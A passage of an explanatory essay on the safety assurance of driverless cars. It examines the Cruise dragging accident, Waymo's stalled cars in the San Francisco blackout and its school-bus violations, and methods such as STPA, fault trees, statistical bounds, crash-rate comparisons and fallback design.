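But to see the need for the missing requirement, engineers only had to know that a person may be under a car after a collision, however she got there. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. Exponent similarly accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Although the accident was unforeseeable, Cruise's engineers could have foreseen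 the need for this ordinary precaution before the crash.

City officials had been complaining about stalled Cruise cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged designers to get a car out of the way quickly. That concern would have been reasonable if cars waited half an hour after every minor collision, but remote staff connected to this car within five seconds, so a short wait would have delayed other drivers very little.

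### What Cruise told the regulators

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had met with it the day after the crash and failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then commissioned a report on its own conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed the report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The lawyers found no proof that anyone intended to deceive the regulators, but they interviewed only people from Cruise and its contractors. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn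 Emanuel represented both GM and Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

The disclosure failure cannot have caused the dragging, which had ended hours earlier, though the two are often told as one story. A company that was fully open with its regulators could have built the same rule into its cars. Disclosure matters because officials need to know about a dangerous rule to decide whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road.

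### Waymo in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit large parts of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed. This explanation is the company's own, and the figure of 7,000 does not show how many cars got stuck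 or for how long.

Asking for help is a sensible rule for one uncertain car. The trouble came from applying it to the whole fleet at the same moment, and simple arithmetic shows how suddenly that can go wrong. Suppose *N* cars each ask for help *a* times an hour, and the remote staff can answer *m* requests an hour. The staff keep up as long as *Na* is no more than *m*. Above that, cars start to queue, and since a waiting car makes no new requests, the queue levels off at

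*N* − *m*/*a*

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 cars rely on a staff that can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day each car makes one request every ten hours, or 100 an hour in total, and no car waits long. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once an hour, about 155 cars will be standing still after 15 minutes, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. If the power stays off, the number of stopped cars will climb towards 700. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars stuck. Halving the requests per car would have the same effect without hiring anyone, and cutting them to 0.3 an hour would remove the queue.

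In the real event, the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote workers need to reach the cars, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. The same power cut could therefore leave cars needing help and prevent remote workers from providing it. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis were also blocking others. It suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff handle each car independently, because some cars have to move before others can.

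During the outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then announced a software update to give every car more information about regional power cuts. The update should lower *a* in the formula, which makes it a better remedy than extra staff alone.

A single dark signal was clearly foreseeable, since the specification covered it. The simultaneous requests were foreseeable too, because power cuts usually darken many signals at once and earthquakes are expected in San Francisco. Before December 2025, someone could have estimated the total number of requests without accident data, by multiplying the number of cars by the requests per car, though it would be unfair to expect Waymo to have predicted the exact size of the queue.

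In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that because the cars handled a blackout badly, regulators should require some proof that they can cope with an earthquake. This is reasonable because an earthquake would combine dark traffic signals and failed phone networks with blocked roads and many more ambulances.

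Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, while Waymo's cars in the same city failed to move or to park somewhere better. Either behavior can count as reaching a state of minimal risk, but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

### One omission, many cars

When engineers leave something out of a driverless car's software, every car that runs the same version has the same omission, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a rule endangers only the people around one car. The Volvo that killed the woman in Tempe used the same system as the other Volvos in Uber's fleet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the dragging.

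A large fleet also meets rare conditions often. Suppose a triggering condition occurs once in a million hours of driving, and each car drives 3,000 hours a year. One car would meet it about once in 333 years, a test fleet of 40 cars about once in eight years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars about three times a year. If the software always responds wrongly, the larger fleet will have about three dangerous events a year because of an omission that the company would probably never have found in testing.

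This arithmetic is a strong reason to stop a fleet after one serious accident. According to Koopman, Cruise kept its cars running after the dragging, and its chief executive justified this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event". The crash as a whole was rare, but every car had the rule that made this one pull over, and a much more ordinary collision could have left someone underneath one of them.

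Waymo's trouble with school buses was less dramatic but recurred over several months. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and, repeatedly, in Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November, but the Austin school district reported further violations, and Waymo issued a software recall in December. The NTSB also opened an investigation in January 2026.

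These events do not by themselves establish a gap in the specification. Waymo's engineers may well have written down the rule about school buses, in which case the cars may have failed to recognise the lights or misjudged when the rule applied. Either way, the situation was foreseeable, because learner drivers study the rule. The violations after the update also show that a company can install the same inadequate fix in every car at once.

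The repetition takes two forms, which cause different kinds of harm. School buses stop at different times and places, so each violation is a separate danger to a few children. A power cut affects hundreds of cars in the same hour. If 1,000 cars each needed help once in 1,000 hours, at random times, the remote staff would get about one call an hour. If a single event caused all 1,000 cars to call within an hour, the staff could not keep up. Statistics for individual cars would not show the difference, because each car would still average one call in 1,000 hours.

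An advantage of shared software is that a company can correct an omission in every car once it has found and understood it, whereas a city cannot quickly retrain all its human drivers.

### Were these just badly run companies?

A simpler explanation is that bad management caused all of these failures. Uber had no safety manager, Cruise let its cars move off after a collision without checking their surroundings, and Waymo had too few people to answer its cars' requests. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman's view that the Waymo outage was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. On this account, "semantic gap" is just another name for ordinary carelessness, and competent managers would have prevented every case.

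This explanation is strongest for Tempe. The company already knew about jaywalking pedestrians and distracted operators, and it corrected the software within months. An attentive operator, a second crew member or the Volvo's own brake might have saved the woman. Because the company had not been careful, the crash gives little support to the theory that even careful engineers fail in open environments.

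The car predicted that a woman walking across the road would travel along the next lane because of omissions in the software's design, specifically in its specified goals and in the rule that discarded her tracking history. The NTSB found no sensor or system failure recorded during the trip. Bad management does not explain the prediction, but it does explain why nobody corrected the design or stopped the car. The design omissions and the management failures were probably both necessary for the death.

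These explanations lead to different remedies. If carelessness were the whole problem, hiring better managers and enforcing the existing procedures would be enough. The Cruise case is a reason to doubt this. California, unlike Arizona, reviewed applications before it let companies test, and the NTSB had described California's requirements as driven by safety. Cruise had permission to operate without a driver, yet its cars still used the pull-over rule on public roads. The approval process may have been too weak, but a reviewer who checked that the car followed its specification would have had no reason to object to the rule.

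How well Koopman's description fits the power cut depends largely on what "management" covers. More staff on duty would have shortened the queue, which fits the description. But the cars were also following a rule that worked for individual cars and failed when the whole fleet followed it. Someone had to specify how often cars could ask for help in a widespread emergency and what they should do if nobody answered. Those are system requirements as much as staffing decisions, and Waymo responded by changing the software.

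None of the three cases proves Burton and colleagues' larger claim that complexity makes such gaps unavoidable. Each missing requirement can be stated in one sentence, such as "Don't move until you know that nobody is under the car". But a missing requirement nearly always looks simple after an accident has revealed it, and it is hard to know how many equally simple requirements the engineers did specify.

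We cannot distinguish between the two explanations using accident reports alone, because well-run companies may have just as many gaps and catch them before anyone is hurt. Records of ordinary drives would help. We would learn more about the size of the gap from how often Uber's software correctly handled people crossing away from marked crossings, over about 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, than from the one trip on which it did not.

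## Can the gap be found and measured before deployment?

A company can collect records of ordinary drives only once it has cars on the road. Before that, engineers can look for missing requirements by analysing and testing the design, and use statistics to estimate how much they have missed. They might find a dangerous rule without knowing how many others there are, or estimate the chance of meeting a new condition without being able to name one.

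The rule that made Cruise's car pull over with a woman underneath it is a good test case for the methods of analysis, because every component was working.

### Pulling over after a collision

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Burton and McDermid explain that the underlying theory divides a system into levels, each of which controls the one below. In a robotaxi service, the company sets rules for its remote staff and its driving software, the staff can instruct the software, and the software commands the brakes, motor and steering. Information returns to the higher levels through sensors, video and incident reports.

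An analyst starts with the harm she wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to it. After a collision there are at least two: the car could move while someone is under it, or it could stand where other traffic might hit it. She then draws the control structure, takes each command in turn, and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "pull over", she might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
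|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | After a scrape, the car stays in a fast lane and a lorry runs into it |
| The software gives it | The car sets off with a person underneath |
| It comes too early or too late | The car sets off before remote staff have seen the video |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops across two lanes, or keeps going while a wheel slips on something |

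Reversing each example gives a requirement. The example about a person under the car becomes "After a collision, the car must not move until it is certain that nobody is under it", a requirement that Cruise's design lacked. In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons why the software might give the command anyway. Even without a fault, a person might be too close to the car for the lidar to detect her, the software might mistake a frontal impact for a side impact, or no sensor might cover the space under the car.

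The table also shows a conflict, because a car that waits for certainty stays in the fast lane longer. STPA doesn't determine how long the car should wait, but the engineers at least learn that they have to decide.

This example benefits from hindsight. Before the accident, an analyst with the same four prompts would have had to imagine for herself that a person could be under the car. The prompts don't guarantee that she would, but they probably make it easier, because someone trying to imagine when pulling over would be dangerous is more likely to think of a trapped pedestrian than someone reviewing a list of components.

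### Fault trees and functional resonance

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, so somebody must already have thought of a car driving off with a person underneath. If the analyst considers only broken parts, the tree will have no branch for Cruise's accident. She can add a branch for a mislabelled collision, but nothing in the method leads her to it.

A fault tree has the advantage of giving a probability. Suppose a person ends up under the car in 2% of collisions, and the software wrongly reports a harmless side impact in 1% of collisions. If these events are independent, they occur together in 0.02 × 0.01 of collisions, or one in 5,000. But a person who is close enough to go under the car may also be too close for the lidar to detect, so the software might make the mistake in half of the collisions where someone ends up under the car. The two events would then occur together in one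 collision in 100, which is 50 times as often. The tree looks the same in both cases, so an analyst who doesn't notice the connection will get the lower figure.

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is designed to find connections of this kind. It assumes that normal variations in how people and machines work can combine to produce unexpected results. For each task, the analyst records its inputs and outputs, what controls it, what it needs and how long it takes, and then traces how variation in one task affects the others. Cruise's remote staff might normally take three seconds to connect to a car, or ten, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second. An analyst who wrote down both times would have seen the problem. FRAM would probably have been even more useful before the San Francisco power cut, when ordinary requests for help and ordinary answering times combined to block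 streets. Unlike a fault tree, FRAM doesn't give the probability of a failure.

Burton and McDermid doubt that the methods in current standards, including STPA, are sufficient for automated driving, because analysts do not yet use them to represent uncertainty or the influence of regulators and managers on the machine. The STPA studies of automated driving that they knew of covered the technical system and its human operators, but not higher levels such as management and regulation. An analyst who had included those levels for Cruise might have considered the city officials who were complaining about stalled cars, and asked what their complaints encouraged designers to do. *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems v1* (2025), by the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group SCSWG, goes further, stating that engineers cannot adequately analyse today's complex systems with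 traditional tools.

That is true of fault trees that contain only broken parts, but less clearly true of trees whose branches come from an STPA. Using the two methods together seems better than choosing between them. One worked example can't show how many more omissions STPA would find in practice. Separate teams would have to analyse the same design without knowing its accident history to measure that.

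### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers can also look for gaps by running the system. In *scenario-based testing*, they describe a type of situation, choose the variables that matter and the range of each, and run specific cases in a simulator or on a track. For "collision with a pedestrian", the variables might be the car's speed, the point of impact, the light and the place where the person comes to rest. One case would be an impact at 30 km/h on the left front corner, on a lit street, with the person ending up behind the front axle. Engineers also need a criterion for passing, for example that the car stays still until somebody has checked.

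ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car pulls over after a scrape, with nobody nearby | Low sun hides pedestrians from the camera, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | The car would stop for an escaped horse, though nobody has tried it | The car drives off with a person underneath, and nobody has thought of it |

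When engineers discover a scenario through analysis or testing, it moves from the bottom row to the top. If it is hazardous, it also moves to the left once they have dealt with it. But nobody can count the undiscovered hazardous scenarios in the bottom right-hand corner.

As in the motorway example, the tests can omit the same thing as the design. Engineers who build a simulator to test whether a car avoids collisions may well end each run at the first contact, since the car has already failed. They would then never see what the car does next, however many speeds and angles they tried. Police crash records could again reveal the omission, because human drivers have also driven off with people under their cars.

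### Thirty million hours without an event

Statistics can set a limit on the harm from scenarios that nobody has identified. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* an hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

*e*^(−*λT*)

The probability of observing no events in *T* hours falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. If engineers observe none, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate *λ* is below 3/*T*. To support the EU's target of 10⁻⁷ an hour, they need 30 million hours without an event. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours. If one event occurs in that time, the limit rises to about 4.7/*T*, and they need 47 million hours.

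Death rates are just as hard to measure. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the American average as roughly one death per 74 million miles. By the same arithmetic, a company would need 222 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. But Waymo could accumulate that distance only by carrying passengers in several cities, long after the decision to deploy.

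Minor collisions are far more common than deaths, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) adds that a large difference from human drivers takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. According to the paper, 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators on board, are enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events. Koopman and Widen are unsure how accurately the rate of minor collisions can predict the rate of deaths. Cruise's accident gives a reason for doubt, because it shows that a car can be good at avoiding small collisions and still do something terrible after a rare large one.

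The 3/*T* rule also requires events to be independent, which they are not during a power cut or after a defective update. Test hours must resemble later use, so hours in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in snow. The system must also stay the same, but software updates change it. Suppose 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, get new software every month. Each version then runs for a total of 250,000 hours, and a month without an event supports an upper limit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ events an hour, 120 times the target.

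A monthly update doesn't produce an entirely new car. If engineers changed only the rule for dark traffic signals, most of the hours driven on the old version should still count. But they have to justify counting those hours by analysing what the update could affect. This is difficult for a retrained neural network, whose behaviour may change in situations that nobody meant to affect. A safety case that simply adds up the hours of every version leaves considerable assurance uncertainty, even if the total is large.

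### Conditions seen only once

A record without hazardous events may still contain surprises, and their frequency says something about how many remain. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate for this during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose that a fleet has logged *N* unusual encounters and engineers have sorted them into types. If *f*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is roughly

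*f*₁/*N*

Suppose engineers have recorded 10,000 unusual encounters, and 60 types appear only once, such as a sofa in the road or a man walking a pony. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter is a new type is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If the fleet logs 500 unusual encounters a day, the engineers should expect about three new types tomorrow.

An encounter picked at random from the log has a 60 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type, and therefore unlike any other in the log. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being unlike any already logged.

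Most new types are harmless, so engineers should also look at how the car behaved. If it responded dangerously in three of the 60 one-off encounters, the same reasoning gives a chance of about three in 10,000 that the next encounter will be both new and dangerous. If it responded dangerously in none, the estimate is zero, which engineers should treat as cautiously as zero events in a short test.

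The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the log. Counting a man with a black pony and a man with a white one as different types raises *f*₁, while filing everything odd under "other" can reduce it to zero. Somebody also has to recognise that an encounter is unusual. Cruise's software registered the woman's collision as a side impact, and if engineers had relied on that label, they would have logged one of the company's most unusual encounters as a routine collision.

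Good and Turing's method assumes that each encounter is an independent draw from a stable mix of conditions. A snowstorm or a move to a new city breaks that assumption. A software update matters less here than for the 3/*T* rule, because the car's software doesn't affect how often sofas fall off lorries. An update can still change what the car logs and which encounters are dangerous, so engineers would have to replay the old encounters with the new version before relying on the second estimate.

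### What the crash records say about Waymo

Deployed fleets now provide much stronger evidence than any test programme could. *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks. Waymo's cars had significantly lower crash rates for all three outcomes examined: any reported injury, airbag deployment and suspected serious injury. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

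The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared how often Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers crash. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers used human driving in the same areas and years as the benchmark, and removed incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, since companies have to report many of these. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises another comparison, based on insurance claims.

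| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | Earlier published crash benchmarks | Intersection crashes with injuries: 96% (95% interval 87–99%); with airbags: 91% (76–98%) |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | Property damage: 88%; bodily injury: 92% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of the latest cars | Property damage: 86%; bodily injury: 90% |
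| IIHS | About 50 million | Drivers in the same areas and years | Police-reportable crashes: 68%; injury crashes: 81% |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo must have had about 64 police-reportable crashes. If crashes are independent, chance alone gives a 95% interval of 49 to 82 crashes, or a reduction of 60% to 76%.

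This interval doesn't account for errors in judging which crashes count. The researchers estimated that 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a person to report. If the true share were 33% and Waymo's crashes were typical, its crash rate would rise by half and the reduction would be 53%. Only a much larger error would eliminate the advantage.

Waymo has published newer figures of its own for a longer distance, but they have not been peer reviewed. Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* puts the distance at over 350 million kilometres, or about 217 million miles. On its safety page, Waymo reports 93% (76) fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which implies about six such crashes compared with about 82 expected from the benchmark. The reduction is large, but six crashes are too few to show much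 about the circumstances in which the cars injure pedestrians.

All this evidence is about one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in San Francisco, although neither company had driven much more than a million miles there without a driver. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. But the mix can't show whether crashes are rarer. If intersection crashes fell by 96% and rear-end crashes by half, rear-end crashes would make up a larger share of the total even though there were fewer of them.

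Even for Waymo, the overall figure averages over differences between cities. In the IIHS study, the crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the IIHS warned that the sample there was small.

### Can a good average excuse a known danger?

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes over 50 million miles, about two-thirds fewer than the 203 or so expected at the human rate. It is natural to conclude that the fleet's remaining gaps are tolerable. Keeping the cars off the road until nobody could find anything wrong with them would have caused roughly 140 extra crashes, if people had made the same journeys by ordinary car.

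Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves the number of deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They concede that such outcomes are probably too specific to be likely. Still, Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses show that a fleet with a good overall safety record can keep making the same mistake.

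The two examples support different objections. The school bus example is about concentrated risk. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would injure 100 people, including one child at a school bus, and a fleet would injure 20, including five children at school buses. Injuries fall by 80%, but the danger to these children is five times as high, and they gain little from the greater safety of adults elsewhere. The stop sign example is about avoidable risk. A human driver who killed someone by ignoring a stop sign could not excuse herself by saying she rarely crashes, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to.

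The objection to avoidable risk is the more convincing of the two. If the company can make its cars stop at stop signs at a reasonable cost, it can have both a good average and fewer deaths, so the average is no argument against the repair. The average may still be a reason to keep the cars running while engineers prepare the repair, if the danger is small and the cars can avoid the worst places.

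Concentrated risk is harder to judge when no repair is available. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which "may not be acceptable" despite the 900 lives saved. People disagree about whether it is fair to make car occupants safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk, and crash statistics can't resolve that disagreement because they measure only the size of the exchange.

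The average crash rate is more informative about undiscovered gaps than Koopman and Widen's examples suggest. Any crashes those gaps caused in Waymo's 50 million miles are already in the total, so the average puts an upper limit on the harm they have been doing on ordinary days. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen in an earthquake or after next month's software update, and Koopman and Widen rightly warn that a single defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes.

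They also warn that a comparison may credit the automation for the effects of other factors. Robotaxis are new cars with modern safety equipment, while the average human drives an older one. Road type also matters. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. The insurance comparison addresses the equipment concern quite well for Waymo, since comparing its fleet with drivers of the latest cars lowered the reductions by only two percentage points.

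### Causal models

Suppose a company's records show that people are injured more often in collisions where its cars then waited than in those where they drove off. This may be because the cars wait mainly after violent collisions, in which people are more likely to be hurt whatever the car does next, rather than because waiting is dangerous. To choose a rule, engineers need to know what would happen if the cars always waited, which they can't learn from the records alone.

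A *structural causal model* is a way to work this out. The modeller lists the relevant variables, draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and writes an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. She can then distinguish

*P*(injury | wait) from *P*(injury | do(wait))

The first is the share of injuries among collisions after which the car happened to wait. The second is the share if somebody made every car wait. To calculate the second share, she removes the arrows that lead into "wait", because the severity of the collision no longer influences the decision, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

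*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes building causal models of a system and its surroundings to define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. The models combine logical rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that a computer can check. Engineers would use them to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in operation.

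For the pull-over rule, a small model might have arrows from "person underneath" to "lidar view blocked", then to "labelled as side impact", then to "car moves". The car injures the person further if it moves while she is underneath. With the earlier figures, it does so in 2% × 50%, or 1%, of collisions. If engineers add a sensor under the car that cuts mislabelling from 50% to 5%, the figure falls to 0.1%. If they make the car wait until someone has looked, it falls to zero, provided that whoever looks can see the space under the car. They can compare these remedies before building either. The first arrow also represents the connection that the fault tree analyst might have missed.

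Zou and colleagues present their approach as a way to close the semantic gap in safety requirements. It could well help make requirements consistent with each other and easier to trace. But if the modeller never thinks of a person under the car, the model will have the same omission as the original specification.

A causal model offers one kind of warning that a list of requirements cannot. The model implies that some variables should be unrelated once others are held constant, and engineers can check this against data. Suppose the model has no arrow from the type of accident to mislabelling, except through speed. If the software mislabels collisions with pedestrians far more often than collisions with cars at the same speed, something is missing from the model. The engineers wouldn't know that the lidar can't detect people close to the car, but they would know to look for another link between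 accident type and mislabelling. They would need enough collisions, real or simulated, to see the pattern. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples, and the natural next test is whether it helps engineers find omissions that weren't already built into the example.

### Rating how hard a task is to assure

If engineers can't list the missing requirements, they might at least predict where many are likely to be missing. Burton and McDermid would do this by assessing systematic task complexity. They would consider how confidently people can define safe behaviour, how unpredictable the technology is, whether anyone can understand what the system did in a critical situation, whether adequate test methods exist, and whether operators could see risk increasing before an accident. Regulators could require this assessment before approving a system, and engineers could use it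 to guide their STPA.

Pulling over after a collision shows why the assessment might be useful. An engineer who went through Burton and McDermid's considerations would probably rate the task among the hardest things the car does, because the collision may have damaged the sensors, people may be lying where people normally never are, and the company will have few real cases to learn from. If the engineer rated it only by the difficulty of driving a few metres at low speed, it would get very little attention.

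Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a more detailed scheme for classifying AI systems. Users give a system a level from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions:

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification, adaptiveness |
| Function | Breadth, depth |
| Operating environment | Diversity, dynamism |
| Independence from human control | Intervention, oversight |

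They then plot the levels on a chart with eight axes, where each system forms one of 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible patterns. This is more informative than a single scale such as SAE's. A shuttle that circles a closed campus and a taxi that drives all over San Francisco can both be at SAE Level 4, but the taxi would be much further out on the axes for the environment.

*Underspecification* is the dimension closest to the semantic gap. It ranks systems by whether people define what they should do through written rules, examples, rewards for trial and error, or only high-level objectives. A high level is a warning that much of the intended behaviour is not written down anywhere. But the ranking reflects the form of the specification, not its quality. The landing-detection logic in the Warsaw accident consisted entirely of written rules, so it would have a low level of underspecification,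 yet those rules did not cover the way the aircraft landed.

Users also cannot add up the eight levels to get a score for danger, because a step from 1 to 2 in adaptiveness may not matter as much as a step from 4 to 5 in dynamism. The area inside the pattern is not a reliable score either, since it changes with the order of the axes. Porter and colleagues evaluated the framework for usability and usefulness, which is appropriate for a classification. That evaluation does not show whether the framework also predicts how hard a system is to assure, but fleet data could. Researchers could rate a number of systems before release, count the new hazardous conditions each meets in its first 100,000 hours, and see whether the systems with higher ratings meet more of them.

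## How can a system stay safe when part of the gap remains?

Engineers will probably release a system with some requirements missing, however thoroughly they analyse and test it, so it also has to behave acceptably in conditions they overlooked. Burton and McDermid distinguish *robustness*, the ability to cope with foreseen events such as low sun shining into a camera, from *resilience*, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. They argue that current car standards mostly produce robustness, because engineers deal with the triggering conditions they find and then argue that the rest are unlikely to cause harm.

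One measure can provide both. Suppose a car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 from 30 km/h. An engineer who lowers its speed near schools, because children run into the road there, makes the car more robust. The lower speed also helps if the detector is slow to recognise someone in a carnival costume, even if nobody foresaw that case, because the 12 metres saved are useful whatever caused the delay.

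### Restriction

The most direct way to deal with an incomplete specification is to let the system do less. According to Burton and colleagues, developers confine Level 4 cars to parts of a city for which they have detailed maps and validation data. They can also exclude snow or high speeds, or take a decision away from the car, such as whether to overtake. Limits on place and weather reduce the variety of surroundings that engineers have to specify, and a ban on overtaking means they don't have to specify how the car should decide when to overtake.

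Burton and colleagues note that these restrictions remove part of the intended function. A taxi that cannot run in heavy rain is unavailable when many people want one, and some of them will drive themselves on wet roads instead.

A restriction can also fail, because it excludes only conditions that somebody has named and that the car can recognise. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to describe a system's operational design domain by its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. A car can reliably stay within geographic limits, but fog can form around it while it drives. If it may drive only when visibility exceeds 100 metres and it enters a fog bank where visibility is 30 metres, it is already outside its domain when it detects the fog. It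 then needs a safe way to leave the fog or stop, so engineers still have to specify some behaviour outside the domain.

### Redundancy

Engineers can also give the car several ways to find out the same thing. Burton and colleagues describe both parallel approaches to sensing and *plausibility checks*, which test whether a result makes sense. For example, a pedestrian cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, so a check might keep her in the car's model even if the detector loses her for one frame.

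How much extra detectors help depends on the rule for combining their results. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that the detectors' errors are independent. If the car brakes when either of two detectors reports someone, it misses 0.01% of pedestrians but has false alarms in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report someone, the figures are reversed. With three detectors and a majority vote, both error rates fall to about 0.03%, but the company has to buy, maintain and test a third detector.

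Redundancy can also greatly reduce the testing that each learned component needs. Suppose a car may miss no more than one pedestrian in a million encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million encounters without a miss. If two detectors fail independently and each misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same person less than once in a million encounters. Engineers would then need only about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each detector.

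The saving depends entirely on the two detectors failing independently. Engineers would need the three million encounters again to measure directly how often both fail together, so they usually have to argue from physics instead. Darkness affects a camera but not a radar, which is a good argument for independence at night, but a parked lorry can hide a child from both. Redundancy also doesn't correct a requirement that is wrong for both detectors.

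Burton and colleagues also expect more use of infrastructure, such as a transmitter that signals to the car whether a traffic light is red. That information doesn't depend on the car's camera. However, a power cut could disable the transmitter and the light together, when the car most needs a second source.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A *fallback* is what the system does when it can't continue normally, such as handing control to a person or stopping. Fallbacks are useful because they don't have to be designed for a particular cause. A car that pulls over when its sensor data stops making sense may stay safe in a condition its engineers never imagined, provided it detects the problem.

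According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the UN rules, a car must reach a *mitigated risk condition* if its user doesn't respond to a request to take over. The rules don't specify how it gets there or where it ends up. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in a parking space.

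These places differ greatly in risk. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, where drivers can see it from only 100 metres away. A driver at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 143 metres to stop, so she hits the car at about 81 km/h. On a straight road she would have more warning, but the danger lasts as long as the car stays there. If 500 vehicles approach in half an hour, and one driver in 10,000 fails to notice the car in time, the chance of a collision is about 5%.

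Driving to the shoulder would usually be safer than waiting in the lane. If the drive takes 20 seconds and carries a one in 1,000 risk of a collision, waiting is about 50 times riskier, at one in 20. But if the car has lost all its cameras, the risk of moving might be one in five, and it should stay where it is. The best fallback therefore depends on what has gone wrong, which the car may not know. The Cruise and Waymo cases in San Francisco showed both sides of this problem.

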